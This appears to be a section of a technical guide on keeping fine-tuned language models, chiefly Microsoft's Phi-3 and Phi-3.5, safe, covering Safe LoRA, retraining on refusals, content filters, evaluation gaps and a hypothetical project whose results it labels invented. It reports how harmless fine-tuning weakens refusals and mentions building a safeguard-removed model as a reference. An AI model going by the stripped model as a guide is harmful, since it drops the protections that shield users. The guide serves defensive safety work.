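The ranking of methods is also uncertain. In *SafeTuneBed*, Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) examined 24 recent protection methods and found that for more than 60% of them, the researchers had used a combination of datasets that nobody else had. Their results for Lisa, a method that alternates between training on safety data and on the task, also conflict with those of Alssum and colleagues in *Unforgotten Safety*. Alssum and colleagues found an attack success rate of 0% when they used Lisa in training on harmless mathematics problems. In *SafeTuneBed*, the rate after training on harmless data reached 39%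 with Lisa but stayed between about 12% and 25% with ordinary LoRA. The two studies started from different versions of Llama-2-7B and judged answers differently.

### Safe LoRA

Safe LoRA changes the weights after fine-tuning and needs no extra data or training. Hsu and colleagues start from the difference between a released model and its pretrained version. For each matrix that LoRA adapted, they compute

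$$V = W_{\text{released}} - W_{\text{pretrained}}.$$

They assume that $V$ contains the directions that matter for safety. Let $\Delta W$ be the change LoRA made, written $BA$ earlier. The method projects it onto those directions:

$$\Delta W \leftarrow C \, \Delta W, \qquad C = V (V^\top V)^{-1} V^\top.$$

Projecting every matrix would remove too much of what the model learned, so the method projects a matrix only when the cosine similarity between $\Delta W$ and $C\,\Delta W$ is below a chosen threshold. Llama-2-7B-Chat needed projection in about 11% of its layers and Llama-3-8B-Instruct in about 35%.

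The formula has a problem when $V$ is square, as it is for the matrices Hsu and colleagues adapted in Llama-2. If the inverse exists, $C$ simplifies to the identity matrix and the projection changes nothing. The method works in practice because its standard version uses a faster approximation,

$$C = \frac{V V^\top}{\lVert V \rVert},$$

where $\lVert V \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This version isn't a true projection. It multiplies each part of the LoRA change by $s^2 / \lVert V \rVert$, where $s$ is the size of the change that post-training made in the same direction. If $\lVert V \rVert$ is 10, a direction with $s = 3$ keeps 90% of the LoRA change and a direction with $s = 0.1$ keeps 0.1%. Safe LoRA may therefore work partly by undoing most of the fine-tuning in the selected layers. That would fit with the evidence from Ponkshe and colleagues that the directions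 of post-training aren't specific to safety.

Hsu and colleagues applied Safe LoRA to Llama-2-7B-Chat after it was fine-tuned on Alpaca. The attack success rate fell from 86.7% to 6.7%, and the model's ordinary answers improved slightly. That rate counts every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so the 86.7% overstates the original damage. The average harmfulness score fell from 2.25 to 1.09 out of 5.

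*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* reports a less favourable trade-off. Its researchers compared the most accurate version from ordinary LoRA with both the safest and the most accurate version from Safe LoRA. These are the results for science questions, with accuracy first and the share of unsafe answers second:

| Model | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA, safest | Safe LoRA, most accurate |
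|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 55.4% / 10.8% | 46.3% / 6.0% | 47.4% / 8.3% |
| Llama 8B | 74.1% / 3.6% | 67.7% / 3.3% | 69.9% / 6.7% |
| Qwen 4B | 75.3% / 14.2% | 76.8% / 8.3% | 76.8% / 8.3% |
| Qwen 8B | 77.7% / 5.7% | 67.8% / 6.6% | 75.9% / 9.7% |

The safest version of Safe LoRA gave fewer unsafe answers than ordinary LoRA in 15 of the 16 pairings of four models and four datasets. Both Llama models lost accuracy on every dataset. But picking the safest of many versions makes any method look safer. When the researchers picked the most accurate version of each method, Safe LoRA was safer in only 11 of the 16 pairings, once by just 0.02 points.

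Repairing safety sometimes reduces accuracy only slightly. On school mathematics, the most accurate Safe LoRA version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama lost less than a point of accuracy, while its share of unsafe answers fell from 6.9% to 3.2%. Choosing the safest version instead would have lowered accuracy by 19 points.

Developers can't apply the standard method to Phi-3 or Phi-3.5, because Microsoft never published the pretrained weights. Hsu and colleagues found that a copy of the released model with its safeguards removed could replace the pretrained version. To repair an accidental fault this way, a Phi developer would have to create and store a deliberately unsafe model. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works for Phi.

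### Retraining on safety examples

A short round of training on refusals is a more practical repair for Phi. It needs only the fine-tuned model and some safety data, perhaps as few as the ten examples that were enough for Guo and colleagues. Developers should also include some harmless requests with helpful answers, and check for over-refusal afterwards.

One round of safety training may not be enough, which is why Microsoft repeated the cycle in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*. Retraining on refusals also won't correct other faults, such as repeating a customer's address. To fix that, the developer has to remove the address from the fine-tuning data and train again from the released model.

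### Filters on requests and answers

A filter blocks harmful text without changing the model. Microsoft's cloud service filters both prompts and answers by default for text models. The default setting covers hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. It blocks medium- and high-severity text but not low-severity text, according to Microsoft's guide to configuring the filters. Microsoft may charge separately for filtering, and customers can switch it off for some deployments.

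Filters for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm miss much of the damage that fine-tuning does. Harmless training can weaken a model's refusals on subjects such as fraud, and a polite, accurate answer about committing fraud may contain none of the four. The filters also won't catch a wrong drug dose or a lost ability in a language. They are still worth having because they keep working when the model's refusals fail, but they protect only the copies of the model that are run with them.

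### Microsoft's guide to testing fine-tuned Phi models

*Evaluate Fine-tuned Phi-3 / 3.5 Models in Azure AI Studio* (Minseok_Song, 2024), published on a Microsoft developer blog, describes how to test a fine-tuned Phi model. Microsoft's fuller version, *Evaluate the Fine-tuned Phi-3 / Phi-3.5 Model in Azure AI Foundry*, warns at the start that fine-tuning can lead to unintended responses.

The procedure measures safety in the same four categories as the filters. It also measures quality in six ways, including relevance, fluency and similarity to a reference answer. Developers set up an OpenAI model such as GPT-4o to judge the answers' quality. They also choose how severe an answer must be to count as a safety defect, which the example sets at "Medium".

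The test prompts come from UltraChat, a public set of ordinary conversations. These prompts can reveal a model that has become abusive in everyday use, but the steps include no harmful requests, so a model that no longer refused anything could easily pass. The procedure also doesn't test the released model for comparison or check for over-refusal, and its sample code cuts answers off after 128 tokens. The guide concludes that a model evaluated this way is "ready for real-world deployment", which the test can't establish.

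Other Microsoft tools fill part of the gap. In its safety evaluations, one GPT-4o model generates adversarial prompts for a developer's application and another labels the risk in each response. In April 2025, Microsoft (2025) introduced an "AI Red Teaming Agent" that runs such attacks automatically against a model. In November, Microsoft (2025) extended it to systems that take actions, with tests for prohibited actions and leaks of sensitive data. Developers still need to run these tools on both the released model and the fine-tuned one to compare them.

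### A Phi-3.5 project from start to finish

Suppose a company has 2,000 past support dialogues about its games console and wants Phi-3.5-mini to answer similar questions. It removes names, addresses and wrong answers from the data, then checks that the released model refuses few of the questions.

Before training, the company tests the released model. Fraser and colleagues suspect that most well-meaning developers don't know that fine-tuning has made their model less safe, and without this baseline the company wouldn't know either. The test includes 400 harmful requests, some of them about fraud and malware, and the 250 safe prompts from XSTest. It also includes support questions, ordinary open questions, and a few hundred facts and sentences in customers' languages. The company also decides at this stage how much change it will accept. It wants the 95% interval to stay below 5 points for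 the increase in compliance with harmful requests and below 10 points for the increase in over-refusal.

For training, it uses LoRA and adds 100 refusals, equal to 5% of the number of dialogues, along with 100 harmless requests that look dangerous. It keeps Phi's original chat template and gradually raises the learning rate to $5 \times 10^{-5}$, the rate Alssum and colleagues used. That rate does not guarantee safety, since their model still lost most of its refusals after ordinary training on mathematics. With 2,200 examples and an effective batch size of 32, three epochs take about 207 updates.

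The company saves a copy after each epoch and tests all three for accuracy, compliance and over-refusal. It also measures perplexity and reads a sample of answers, in case the model has started writing nonsense that a judge mislabels. The second-epoch copy is the most accurate. The following results are invented, but the released model's 20% matches what Wang, He and colleagues found for Phi-3.5-mini with direct questions.

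| Test | Released | Epoch 2 | First repair | Second repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 20% | 27% | 14% | 19% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 24% | 20% | 32% | 26% |
| Support questions answered correctly | 58% | 81% | 80% | 80% |

The copy from the second epoch fails because its compliance rose by 7 points, with an interval from about 1 to 13. The company first tries briefly training it on 50 more refusals. This makes the model safer than the released one, but it refuses nearly a third of the safe prompts. The company then goes back to the copy from the second epoch and retrains it on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers to harmless requests. This brings compliance to 1 point below the released model's, with an interval from −6.5 to +4.5, while over-refusal is 2 points higher, with an interval from about −6 to +10. Both results are just within the limits.

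By now the company has used the same prompts to choose between several versions, so the winning version may have scored well partly by luck. Before releasing that version, the company tests both it and the already released model on new harmful and harmless requests. It also repeats the whole training with another random seed to see whether the recipe works reliably.

If the model passes, the company can run it on a server behind filters and keep the LoRA matrices in a separate file, so that it can withdraw them quickly if users find a fault. For an offline app, the company should set stricter limits and use more test prompts, because it may not be able to recall every copy. If the model still fails after several repairs, the company can use the released Phi-3.5-mini and put its support instructions in the system prompt. The answers may be worse, but this avoids the damage from fine-tuning.
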